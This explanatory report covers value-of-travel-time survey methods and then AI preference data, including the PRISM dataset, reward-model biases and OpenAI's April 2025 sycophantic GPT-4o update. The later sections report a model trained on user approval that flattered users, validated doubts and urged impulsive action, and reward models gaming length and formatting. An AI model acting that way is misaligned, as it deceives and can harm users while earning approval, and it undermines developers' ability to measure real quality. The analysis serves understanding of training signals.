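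Without the noise, this is the same rule as in random utility. The noise is four times as large for a question about 20 minutes as for a question about 5 minutes.

Analysts must also decide whether the noise is additive or multiplicative. Additive noise has the same size for every trip, so a £1 difference in fare has the same effect on a £2 bus ride as on a £100 train journey. Multiplicative noise grows in proportion to the quantities the traveller compares, so relative differences matter. In a random valuation model with multiplicative noise, someone who values time at £6 an hour is as likely to pay for a faster trip at a boundary value of £12 an hour as someone who values time at £12 an hour is at a boundary value of £24.

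The table gives the average values for both countries. The first row uses additive noise and the others use multiplicative noise, which the random valuation models treat as error.

| Model | Britain, utility | Britain, valuation | Denmark, utility | Denmark, valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | £2.93 | £1.93 | 38 kr | 21 kr |
| Multiplicative noise | £2.23 | £1.65 | 19 kr | 19 kr |
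| With income and details of the current trip | £3.28 | £2.20 | 46 kr | 29 kr |
| With unexplained differences between people | £5.17 | £4.03 | 112 kr | 86 kr |

Estimates of the value of travel time from the same British answers range from £1.65 to £5.17 an hour depending on the model, and estimates from the Danish answers vary even more. Random utility models gave values 1.3 to 1.85 times as high as random valuation models in every comparison except the Danish one with only multiplicative noise. Random valuation models fitted the answers better in every comparison.

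The results followed much the same pattern in both countries, which surprised Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues. They suspected that the two studies' very similar survey designs might be influencing the results. If so, the agreement between the countries is weaker evidence about travellers than it seems.

Ojeda-Cabral and Chorus tested the two approaches on simulated choices, where they knew the true rule. Dekker and colleagues report that the model that matched the true rule always fit the choices better, which is a good reason to trust fit when choosing between the two. But when the questions covered a wide range of time savings, the wrong model also gave wrong values of time. A wide range helps analysts measure unusual values, so surveys that use one well also make choosing the right model more important.

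### Why officials don't always adopt the model that fits best

In the 2022 Dutch survey, random valuation with multiplicative noise fitted the answers best and gave lower values of time. The researchers still used random utility with additive noise for the official values, because they wanted to compare the results with those of the previous Dutch study and thought nobody yet understood well enough why the two approaches disagree. They also found that the two approaches gave closer results when the model accounted for the time and cost of each person's current trip.

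| Country | Where the noise applies | Type of noise | Unexplained differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Value of time | Multiplicative | Log-uniform |
| Norway | Value of time | Multiplicative | Lognormal |
| Netherlands | Utility of each route | Additive | Lognormal |
| Germany | Utility of each route | Additive | None |

A model can fit survey answers well without correctly separating noise from real differences between people. The researchers who chose the British model acknowledged that it probably gives too low a value, because it likely treats some real differences as noise. They found this hard to correct.

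Economic theory provides another reason for caution. Cost–benefit analysis assumes that money saved on a trip is valuable because people can spend it on something else. Dekker and colleagues explain that random valuation is compatible with this assumption but multiplicative noise is hard to reconcile with it, because the noise would also affect the benefit people get from the rest of their spending. They recommend giving theory a larger role in the next British study, and having officials discuss these modelling choices with the analysts instead of leaving them to statistical fit.

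That seems sensible for decisions that affect what the value means. Rejecting a model because it gives an inconvenient answer would be less sensible, and a preference for continuity can have the same effect. If the earlier method gave values that were too high, repeating it will make the new values comparable but also too high.

### Who agrees to answer

None of these models can correct for people who never take part. The 2009 Dutch survey recruited respondents from a commercial internet panel, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. Its estimates of the value of time were implausibly low. Börjesson and colleagues attribute this to the panel's members, most of whom had plenty of time to fill in surveys and some of whom did so to supplement their income.

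In 2011 the researchers recruited new people at stations, bus stops, petrol stations and car parks, as they had in 1997. Even after the model accounted for income, age, sex and other characteristics, panel members' values of travel time were lower than the new recruits' by 57% for commuting, 53% for business travel and 36% for other trips. The low values appeared in every group of panel members, so giving more weight to groups that the panel under-represented did not help much.

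For example, suppose half of commuters are busy and value their time at £16 an hour, and the other half value theirs at £6, so the true average is £11. If 20% of the busy commuters answer the survey and 60% of the others do, busy people make up only a quarter of respondents, and the survey average is £8.50. If the same is true at every age and income, the survey will still have the right mix of ages and incomes, so weighting by them will not change the average.

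Dekker and colleagues point out that a sample doesn't need to mirror the population in every way. If long trips are rare, for example, researchers may recruit more people who make them, because this helps show how the value of time changes with distance. They can correct the balance afterwards, but only for characteristics they have measured, and they usually haven't measured how busy people are.

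The Dutch researchers set the overall level of the value of time from the 2011 recruits alone, but used both the recruits and the panel to estimate how it varies with characteristics such as age and income. The panel had many more people, including 1,008 car commuters compared with 150 in 2011. This compromise works if panel members differ from each other in the same way as other people do, even though their values of time are lower.

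Norwegian researchers planned for this problem in their 2018 survey by recruiting from an internet panel, from the postal service's email register, and in person during trips. The panel members again had lower values, and the researchers gave their answers less weight, which raised the official values.

According to Dekker and colleagues, Halse and colleagues also found higher values in the Norwegian survey among people who answered during a trip, and among those who answered on the spot when an interviewer approached them. Saving time may matter more to someone sitting on a slow train. It isn't clear whether this makes the answers more or less accurate. People also pay for real trips while travelling, but they might exaggerate a temporary annoyance. The people who answered on the spot chose to do so instead of answering later, so they may also have been different to begin with.

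Approaching travellers in person costs more than using a panel and can miss short trips. In the British survey of 2014–15, interviewers approached many people on long journeys, and the average commute in the sample was much longer than in the government's regular National Travel Survey. Hess and colleagues report an overall response rate of 37% for this method, and many of the people who refused may well have been in a hurry.

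The Dutch returned to an internet panel for about 80% of respondents in their 2022 survey, but they chose one that invites its members instead of letting them sign up. They doubled the reward from €1.50 to €3 and removed people who answered too fast, contradicted themselves or always chose the option on the same side. These exclusions reduced the sample from 9,536 to 7,644. Such checks can remove bots and careless respondents, but the sample still lacks busy people who never joined the panel.

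### Did the value of time really fall?

People become less sensitive to cost as they get richer, so the value of time should rise with income unless travelling becomes less unpleasant. Börjesson and colleagues compared national surveys from different years and mostly found lower values than the rise in income would suggest. In many cases the value fell over time.

Dutch car commuters valued their time at €12.10 an hour in 1997 and €10.90 in 2011, adjusted for inflation, although average income in the sample had risen by 29%. With that rise in income, the 1997 model would have predicted €14.85. Other Dutch results are harder to explain. At constant income, the value for business travel rose by 41% on trains but fell by 41% on local public transport, where the 2011 figure relied partly on 11 new recruits.

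In Sweden, the value of travel time on public transport fell by 6–11% between 1994 and 2008 in five of six categories, despite higher incomes. It rose by 6% in the sixth, long-distance buses. Börjesson and colleagues warn that their main calculations treat each person's repeated answers as independent, which makes these changes look more certain than they are.

Swedish car surveys suggest that the method is a more likely cause than travel becoming less unpleasant, for example because people can now work or watch films on a train. In 2007, researchers repeated the 1994 survey of drivers as exactly as they could, with the same questionnaire, software, market research firm, roads and time of year, and even the original mistakes. They changed only the cost differences, which they raised by 40% to keep up with inflation and economic growth. A year later, a new survey used a different method.

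| Year | How researchers found drivers | Share who answered | Value of time, adjusted for income and trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Number plates of passing cars | 65% | Not significantly different from 2007 |
| 2007 | Number plates of passing cars | 55% | Baseline |
| 2008 | Random sample from the population register | 36% | 30% lower than 2007 |

The exact repeat suggests that the value of time rose roughly as the differences between richer and poorer drivers would predict. Then it apparently fell by 30% in one year. The financial crisis had begun, but Börjesson and colleagues note that it didn't affect the economy immediately, and their model accounted for income. Drivers' preferences are unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the change of method probably explains most of the drop.

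Lower response rates may be the reason, if busy people were the first to stop answering. The change on Swedish public transport fits this explanation. In 1994, interviewers approached passengers on board, and more than 95% agreed to take part. In 2008, they approached passengers on platforms, where people in a hurry could more easily avoid them, and only 53–76% agreed. In the Netherlands, the share of recruits who completed the survey fell from 59% to 48%.

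Börjesson and colleagues conclude that the value of time has most likely risen with income and that the surveys failed to detect it. Their evidence doesn't isolate response rates as the cause. The 2008 car survey also used higher prices and more kinds of question, and the Swedish public transport survey went from four attributes in 1994 to two in 2008. The researchers were able to adjust for only some of these changes.

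They also avoided mixed logit for most of their comparisons, even though it fits better. When a survey uses a narrow range of prices, the estimated tail of the distribution depends more on the analyst's assumptions than when the range is wide. An apparent change in the average between two years could then come entirely from the part of the distribution that one survey didn't cover.

Uncertainty about trends directly affects official values, because governments must update them between surveys. Britain raises its values in proportion to income, while the Netherlands, after its 2009–11 study, raised its values by half of real income growth. If incomes grow by 20%, the British value rises by 20% and the Dutch value by 10%.

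To find out which is right, Börjesson and colleagues recommend trying harder to recruit busy people. If that fails, they suggest using records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer, such as ticket sales and road charges.

### Turning a distribution into one official value

After modelling how the value of time varies, researchers still have to turn the results into a single number. In Britain, Hess and colleagues applied their model to trips from the National Travel Survey for 2010 to 2012. They calculated an expected value of time for each trip from details such as its length, its cost and the traveller's income, then averaged these values using weights that made the trips representative of the whole country. In the Netherlands, Norway and Germany, researchers instead apply their models to the people who answered the value of time survey and adjust the weights to match the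 travelling population.

British analysts also give longer trips more weight, because someone who travels further is more likely to use any particular road that the government improves. Suppose one person travels 5 miles and values time at £8 an hour, while another travels 45 miles and values it at £12. The simple average is £10, but the average weighted by distance is £11.60. Dutch analysts weight by the duration of the trip, while Norwegian and German analysts weight by neither distance nor duration. Some of the difference between countries' official values therefore comes from this choice rather than from differences between their travellers.

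The final estimates are less precise than they look. Dekker and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±25% for commuting and ±60% for other non-work trips. For the British value of £5.12 an hour for other non-work trips, that is roughly £2 to £8.

### Whose income should count?

Two people who dislike an hour of travel equally can have different values of time, because money matters more to one than to the other. If a pound matters three times as much to a cleaner as to a lawyer, the lawyer will pay three times as much to save an hour.

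A government that used each group's own value of travel time would therefore favour projects for richer people. Rail passengers tend to have higher incomes than bus passengers, and Londoners have higher incomes than people in the north of England. So for commuting and other trips outside work, Britain uses the same value for everyone, whatever their income and whether they travel by car, bus or train. Many other countries use different values for different kinds of transport.

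The British researchers considered four ways to deal with income. They could use each traveller's actual income when calculating the average value of time, treat everyone as having the average income, leave income out of the model, or give more weight to benefits for poorer people. They rejected leaving income out because the model would attribute its effect to other variables, such as distance. The current values use actual incomes, so richer travellers raise the average, which is then applied equally to everyone's time.

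A single value can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Dekker and colleagues give the example of a government choosing between a tram and better bus lanes for a low-income housing estate. Tram tickets cost much more than bus tickets, and the residents would rather save money than time. The standard value would overstate what the tram's time savings are worth to them, so the government might build the tram when the residents would have preferred the bus.

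Dekker and colleagues think that analysts would ideally use people's actual values to measure how much each group gains from a project, then give more weight to gains for poorer groups. The Treasury already publishes such weights. But they know of no transport project where anyone has done the full analysis, which would have to trace who ends up with the benefits. For example, if a faster bus makes an estate more attractive, landlords may raise the rent, and the tenants may end up paying for the time they save.

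## The PRISM dataset: what people say they want from AI answers and what they rate highly

Most preference datasets record which response an annotator preferred but little about the annotator, so nobody can check the labels against what the same person says they want. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, allows this check. Its participants said what matters to them in an AI system's answers, then talked to AI systems and rated the answers.

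### How PRISM was built

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid online studies. They aimed for 300 people each in Britain and the United States who matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 70 minutes. They were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Members of internet panels gave unusually low values of travel time in the Netherlands and Norway, so people who sign up for paid online tasks may be unusual judges of AI answers too.

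Participants first completed a survey. They described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of eight attributes, such as being factual or creative.

Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. They typed an opening message and saw up to four answers, each from a different language model in a pool of 21. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated that model's first answer on seven of the eight attributes, said how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and wrote comments.

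*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from the dataset. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, but it was also much longer, so we can't tell from this pair whether accuracy or length mattered. Kirk and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem by telling the models to use at most 50 words, but the average answer had 89.

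### Turning answers into numbers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test whether people give high ratings to the attributes they call important. They analysed 29,347 opening answers from the 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants. For each of the seven attributes that appeared both in the survey and after the conversations, they chose a feature of the text that a computer could measure.

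| Attribute | Average importance, 0 to 100 | Measure in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the request |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Few defects, such as cut-off endings or repetition |
| Safety | 80.5 | Words of caution, such as "be careful" |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" |
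| Creativity | 69.8 | Varied vocabulary |
| Fit with the participant's values | 54.2 | Similarity in meaning to the participant's self-description |

They also measured five features that the survey had no question about: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

People ask about different things, and some are more generous raters than others. Chen and colleagues therefore compared only answers that the same person had rated in response to the same message. If someone gave four answers 80, 60, 50 and 30, the average is 55, and the analysis uses the differences from it: +25, +5, −5 and −25. It treats length and the other features in the same way. In simplified form, the model is

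rating = conversation level + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + noise

The conversation level accounts for everything the four answers share, including the topic and how generously the rater scores. The model effect accounts for how well each language model generally does, so that raters don't appear to prefer length merely because better models write more. The position effect accounts for where the answer appeared on the screen.

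### What raised and lowered the ratings

The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, with the other features held constant.

| Feature | Change in rating, points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Few defects | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect on ratings, although the survey had no slider for it. The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven that stood in for surveyed attributes.

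These effects are still modest. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest scores were 52 points apart. The model effects and positions alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. The weights also depended on the request. Length affected scores more when the participant wrote a long message or raised a controversial topic, and refusals lowered scores less when the topic was controversial.

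Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from a single model, so differences between models could not affect the comparison. Longer answers still scored higher, though the effect fell to 1.84 points.

The preference for length also seems to last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and had them choose between the opening answers of four models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Two of the models had been further trained on PRISM ratings. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the model they started from, so training on the ratings apparently passed the preference on to them.

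### Did people reward what they said they wanted?

Someone who says that factuality matters most to them should give extra credit to factual answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each feature depend on the person:

person's weight = average weight + γ × importance to that person

They measured importance relative to the person's other sliders, because many people rate nearly everything as important. If γ is zero, the sliders don't help predict how that person rates answers. γ averaged 0.09 of a rating point across the seven attributes (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Even if γ were 0.25, a large difference in stated priorities would barely change the ratings.

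γ rose to 0.93 when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other people's opinions of each model. Participants had judged how well their top-rated answers did on each attribute, and the researchers averaged these judgements for each model. People who cared more about hearing several viewpoints, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found good at presenting them. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so the models' general quality can't explain it.

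The sliders therefore contained information about what people rate highly. But the effect was small, about one point on a 100-point scale, and the averages describe models rather than individual answers.

### Why written comments did better

The comments after each conversation were more informative about length. Using a set of search rules, the researchers found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. The published estimate is that someone who asked for shorter answers in a third of their other conversations would have a length weight about 2 points lower. The link remained when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't only explaining the rating they had just given. The relative priorities from the sliders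 added no detectable information about this weight.

This is probably because a person who writes "too long" is describing the feature that the researchers measured, unlike a person who moves a slider for factuality. People who wrote comments had also just read some answers, so they had something specific to complain about.

The comments were much less useful for predicting which answers people would prefer. A model with no personal information put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order. Adding the comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while adding the sliders lowered it by 0.23. The difference between the two was unlikely to be due to chance, but it came mostly from the sliders making predictions worse. When the researchers combined the sliders with other people's opinions of the models, the comments had no clear advantage. A better general model, still with no personal information,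 improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

The search rules probably undercount the requests in people's comments. They found only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader found, and about a quarter of their matches were wrong. Better rules might make the comments more useful.

### Telling an AI agent what to choose

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with choices more directly. They asked 267 American adults which lottery they preferred in each of 13 pairs. Participants then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One copy received the participant's 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs.

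Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because the researchers paid each person according to one lottery from the new set. The participant might have chosen that lottery, or the agent might have chosen it based on the participant's earlier choices or instructions. Participants earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5. They didn't know that the researchers would use their new choices to score the agent, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

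| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions. Two easy choices, such as between a lottery and an obviously better one, gave only 68%. A simple economic model with a logit formula, fitted to each person's 13 choices, did about as well as the agent, at 75%.

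The gap was largest among people whose choices showed patterns like the Allais paradox. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Under standard expected utility theory, dividing both chances of winning by four shouldn't change the preference. Choices and instructions did about equally well for participants who showed none of the four possible patterns, but the estimates imply that choices did about seven percentage points better for those who showed all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain, since they must describe how they treat certainty as well as how much risk they accept.

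Choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of participants and less accurate ones for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants couldn't tell which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

### Neither study measures hypothetical bias

Chen and colleagues call the sliders stated preferences and the ratings revealed preferences. Kirk and colleagues deliberately avoid the term "revealed preferences" and call the ratings "contextual". By the travel researchers' definition, both are stated preferences, because participants give up nothing for either.

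| Comparison | One measure | The other measure | What depended on the other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 91 | Survey choices | Real trips | The toll and the travel time |
| PRISM | Importance of attributes | Ratings of answers | Which model the conversation continued with |
| Lottery experiment | Written instructions | Choices between lotteries | A possible bonus |

On State Route 91, commuters and survey respondents faced the same kind of choice, but only the commuters paid. PRISM asks participants two different questions, one about attributes in general and one about four particular answers, but the consequences of answering hardly differ. The closest parallel is the British survey in which the same travellers gave different values of time in different games.

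PRISM ratings did have one small consequence, since participants had to keep talking to the model they rated highest. This may have made the ratings worse, because Kirk and colleagues admit that some people may have chosen an offensive model because it was more interesting to talk to.

The gap in the lottery experiment comes from the difficulty of putting a preference into words. Both the choices and the instructions could affect the bonus, so this gap, too, can't come from a difference between real and imaginary money.

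A study of hypothetical bias would need people who pay for AI answers or depend on them. Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they might have asked what participants would pay. *PRISM-X* did ask, and participants said they would pay $0.43 a week more for a model tailored to their own ratings than for the standard one, but these offers were hypothetical too. Offers and ratings gave the same favourite model 72% of the time, while ratings and other explicit judgements agreed with behaviour, such as which model the person wrote to first, only about 30–39% of the time. With four models, chance alone would give about 25%. But behaviour in a short experiment is a weak sign of preference, since people may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them.

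### Poor self-knowledge, weak measures or missing questions?

People may not know what they want. The lottery experiment offers some support for this, because Claude wrote better descriptions of people's preferences than they wrote themselves. But Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long, so effort and writing skill may matter as much as self-knowledge. GPT-5.4's descriptions were no better than the participants' own.

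Poor self-knowledge is at most part of the explanation in PRISM, since people who asked for shorter answers did care less about length. But participants judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and those who said they chose an answer because it was factual had usually judged it to be factual. They may have sincerely wanted informative answers without noticing that length was part of what made an answer seem informative.

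The text measures were also weak, which explains more of the missing link between sliders and ratings. Counting numbers and capitalised words gives almost no information about whether an answer is true. By that count, "Jacob Zuma" scores about 50 per 100 words and GPT-4's correct answer about 15, though Chen and colleagues excluded answers of fewer than three words, so this pair isn't in their analysis. Their measure of factuality was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer, and the measures of safety and helpfulness did no better, so a person could rate factual answers highly every time and still appear in the analysis not to care about them.

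Other people's opinions were a better measure, and the link appeared when they were used. This result is inconclusive because averaging many opinions also removes noise, and models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on all of them. A better test would have independent readers check each answer for accuracy without seeing the ratings.

The survey gave no warning that length would matter so much because it didn't ask about length. Adding a slider for it would be easy, but some preferences may be hard to capture with any list of questions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rewarded or voted for in real life, such as research papers and short stories. They compared models that learned directly from the texts with models that were given only scores on criteria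 an AI system could put into words. In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, the written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the models trained on the texts could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. An AI system searched extensively for these criteria, so a person with a few minutes and some sliders would probably capture less.

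### What to vary and what to record

To learn why people prefer an answer, a dataset builder should vary its main attributes independently, as travel researchers vary time and cost. The PRISM results suggest starting with accuracy, length, formatting and refusals. A builder could write eight versions of an answer to one question, covering every combination of correct or incorrect, short or long, and with or without a list. Comparing a short correct version with a long incorrect one shows whether people will give up accuracy for length. Some longer versions should add useful detail and others only padding, because otherwise the longer answers would always contain more information.

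Making all the answers equally long would not achieve the same thing. If every answer in PRISM had been 50 words long, we could not tell from the ratings how much people value length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs of answers that differ in one such attribute at a time. Reward models and other AI judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. When the answers differed in vagueness or jargon, the AI judges disagreed with people in more than half of cases. Pairs like these help find a problem, but correcting one attribute alone can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised a chatbot for long answers during training. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident, and it got more factual questions wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models trained on data selected to remove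 a preference for long answers sometimes preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

A few bad labels can cause such problems. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs that differed only in formatting and falsely labelled the formatted version as better. The pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training pairs, and those with lists made up 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred bold answers 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Developers can check for this with pairs in which people rejected the longer, more formatted answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs from a public website where users vote on answers.

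A builder should give each annotator an anonymous identifier and keep it with every label. Annotators should also describe in their own words how long they like answers to be and how much formatting they like, both before they start and after they have seen some answers. These descriptions may stay useful for a long time. In PRISM, 92% of returning participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. Age, gender and similar details help show who is missing from a sample, but they are a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer. Adding demographics and experience with AI to Chen and colleagues' model made its predictions 0.55 percentage points worse.

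Each annotator also needs to judge many more answers than PRISM participants did. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, but six conversations were far too few to measure this for any one person. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations suggest that even if people differed twice as much, the correlation would be at most about 0.13.

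## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and user approval as a training signal

Researchers paid PRISM's participants to talk to chatbots, but people use ChatGPT for their own reasons, such as finishing an essay or asking about a rash. ChatGPT users' reactions therefore look more like records of real trips. In April 2025, OpenAI added a new reward that used these reactions to train ChatGPT, but it withdrew the resulting model within days.

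### A new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward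 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In an invented example, someone asks ChatGPT whether to leave a secure job to sell candles, and the model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer. The candid answer scores 1 point higher on the primary signal, while the flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher on the thumbs signal. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model, λ, is 0.5.

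| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Candid answer's lead | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Candid answer 7.4 times as likely |
| 70% | 30% | 0.25 | Candid answer 1.6 times as likely |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 | Flattering answer 1.6 times as likely |

Only the weights on the two signals change from row to row. The weights are also hard to interpret, because reward scores have no natural unit. If the thumbs scores were twice as spread out, a 30% weight would be enough to make the flattering answer more likely. OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights.

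### Why the tests missed it

Most of OpenAI's checks favoured the update. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

The expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, were less sure. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

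The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on much the same measures. A model that has learned to earn approval should score well on such a test whether or not its answers help anyone.

The test may also have failed to predict what users would like over time. Fortune quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but annoyed Coca-Cola's customers. She guessed that flattering answers probably win when people compare two answers, but that users hate constant flattery.

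### How OpenAI withdrew the update and what it changed

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and other signals had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. These signals included user feedback, which had also helped to cause the problem. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

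The April update can't have caused all of the trouble. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders began to receive emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those people would probably have clicked thumbs-up on its replies. The Decoder reports that the investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often such harm occurs or how much of it the chatbot caused.

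In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy before release, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also planned to take hands-on testing more seriously.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company then changed its training by scoring its next models' answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, these figures may overstate the improvement, for the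 same reason that the April A/B test was misleading.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of how it wanted ChatGPT to respond to people in distress.

GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides which model answers each request. OpenAI still trained it on user behaviour, namely when users switched models and which responses they preferred, but also on measured correctness.

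### What makes a real choice good evidence

A toll-lane driver's choice is informative for reasons that mostly don't apply to clicking thumbs-up. So although a click is real behaviour, the April update is weaker evidence than it seems against the advice to prefer real behaviour to surveys.

The driver pays, so taking the express lane makes sense only if the trip seems worth the toll. The driver then sees the result within minutes and can choose differently the next day. Drivers can still misjudge how much time they save, as many did in California, but one who keeps paying the toll without saving time has a good chance of noticing. The analyst also knows which option the driver turned down and can link the payment to a single trip.

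| Choice | What it costs the chooser | Is the result soon clear? | Is the alternative known? | Does it concern one trip or answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll lane | Money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Almost nothing | Often not | No | Yes |
| Choice between two answers | Almost nothing | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Continued use | Time | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Paid subscription | Money | Partly | Rarely | No |

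Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and ChatGPT wrongly reassures the user that they are. The user clicks thumbs-up and may never learn that the answer was wrong. A thumbs-down is more informative because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong. But neither click shows how the answer compares with another, and some people click thumbs-up more readily than others.

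ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. This supplies the alternative that is missing when a user rates a single answer, and it produces the same kind of data as a paid annotator's label. But the user still has nothing at stake in the choice and usually makes it before trying out either answer.

Continued use takes time, and someone who keeps getting broken code will probably go elsewhere. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success.

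People can also return to a chatbot because they are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that even people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model. Return rates don't distinguish this attachment from usefulness. They can also fall when a chatbot solves a problem so thoroughly that the user has no need to come back.

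Of the signals users give, a subscription is the most like a toll, because it costs money. Someone who pays $20 a month presumably expects at least $20 worth of benefit, unless they have forgotten to cancel. But if everyone faces the same price, the company learns only whether each person values the service at more or less than that price. It could vary the price at random, as Lyft did with its fares, and learn much more about what the whole service is worth to people. It still wouldn't learn which of a subscriber's hundreds of answers were good, and the clicks that do identify good answers are free.

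All four signals also have a weakness that drivers' choices of road don't, because a chatbot's answer can itself persuade the user that it is good. If users mistakenly approve of 5% of bad answers, an analyst measuring their preferences has a modest amount of error to deal with, but a developer who trains a model on those approvals makes the problem worse by rewarding the model for producing more such answers.

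Users' real choices, like those of drivers on the Californian toll roads, are better evidence of what people will choose than of how much they benefit. Developers can use approval data to predict what users will approve of, at least in the short run, but they need other evidence that the answers are good for users.

### Which users are paying attention?

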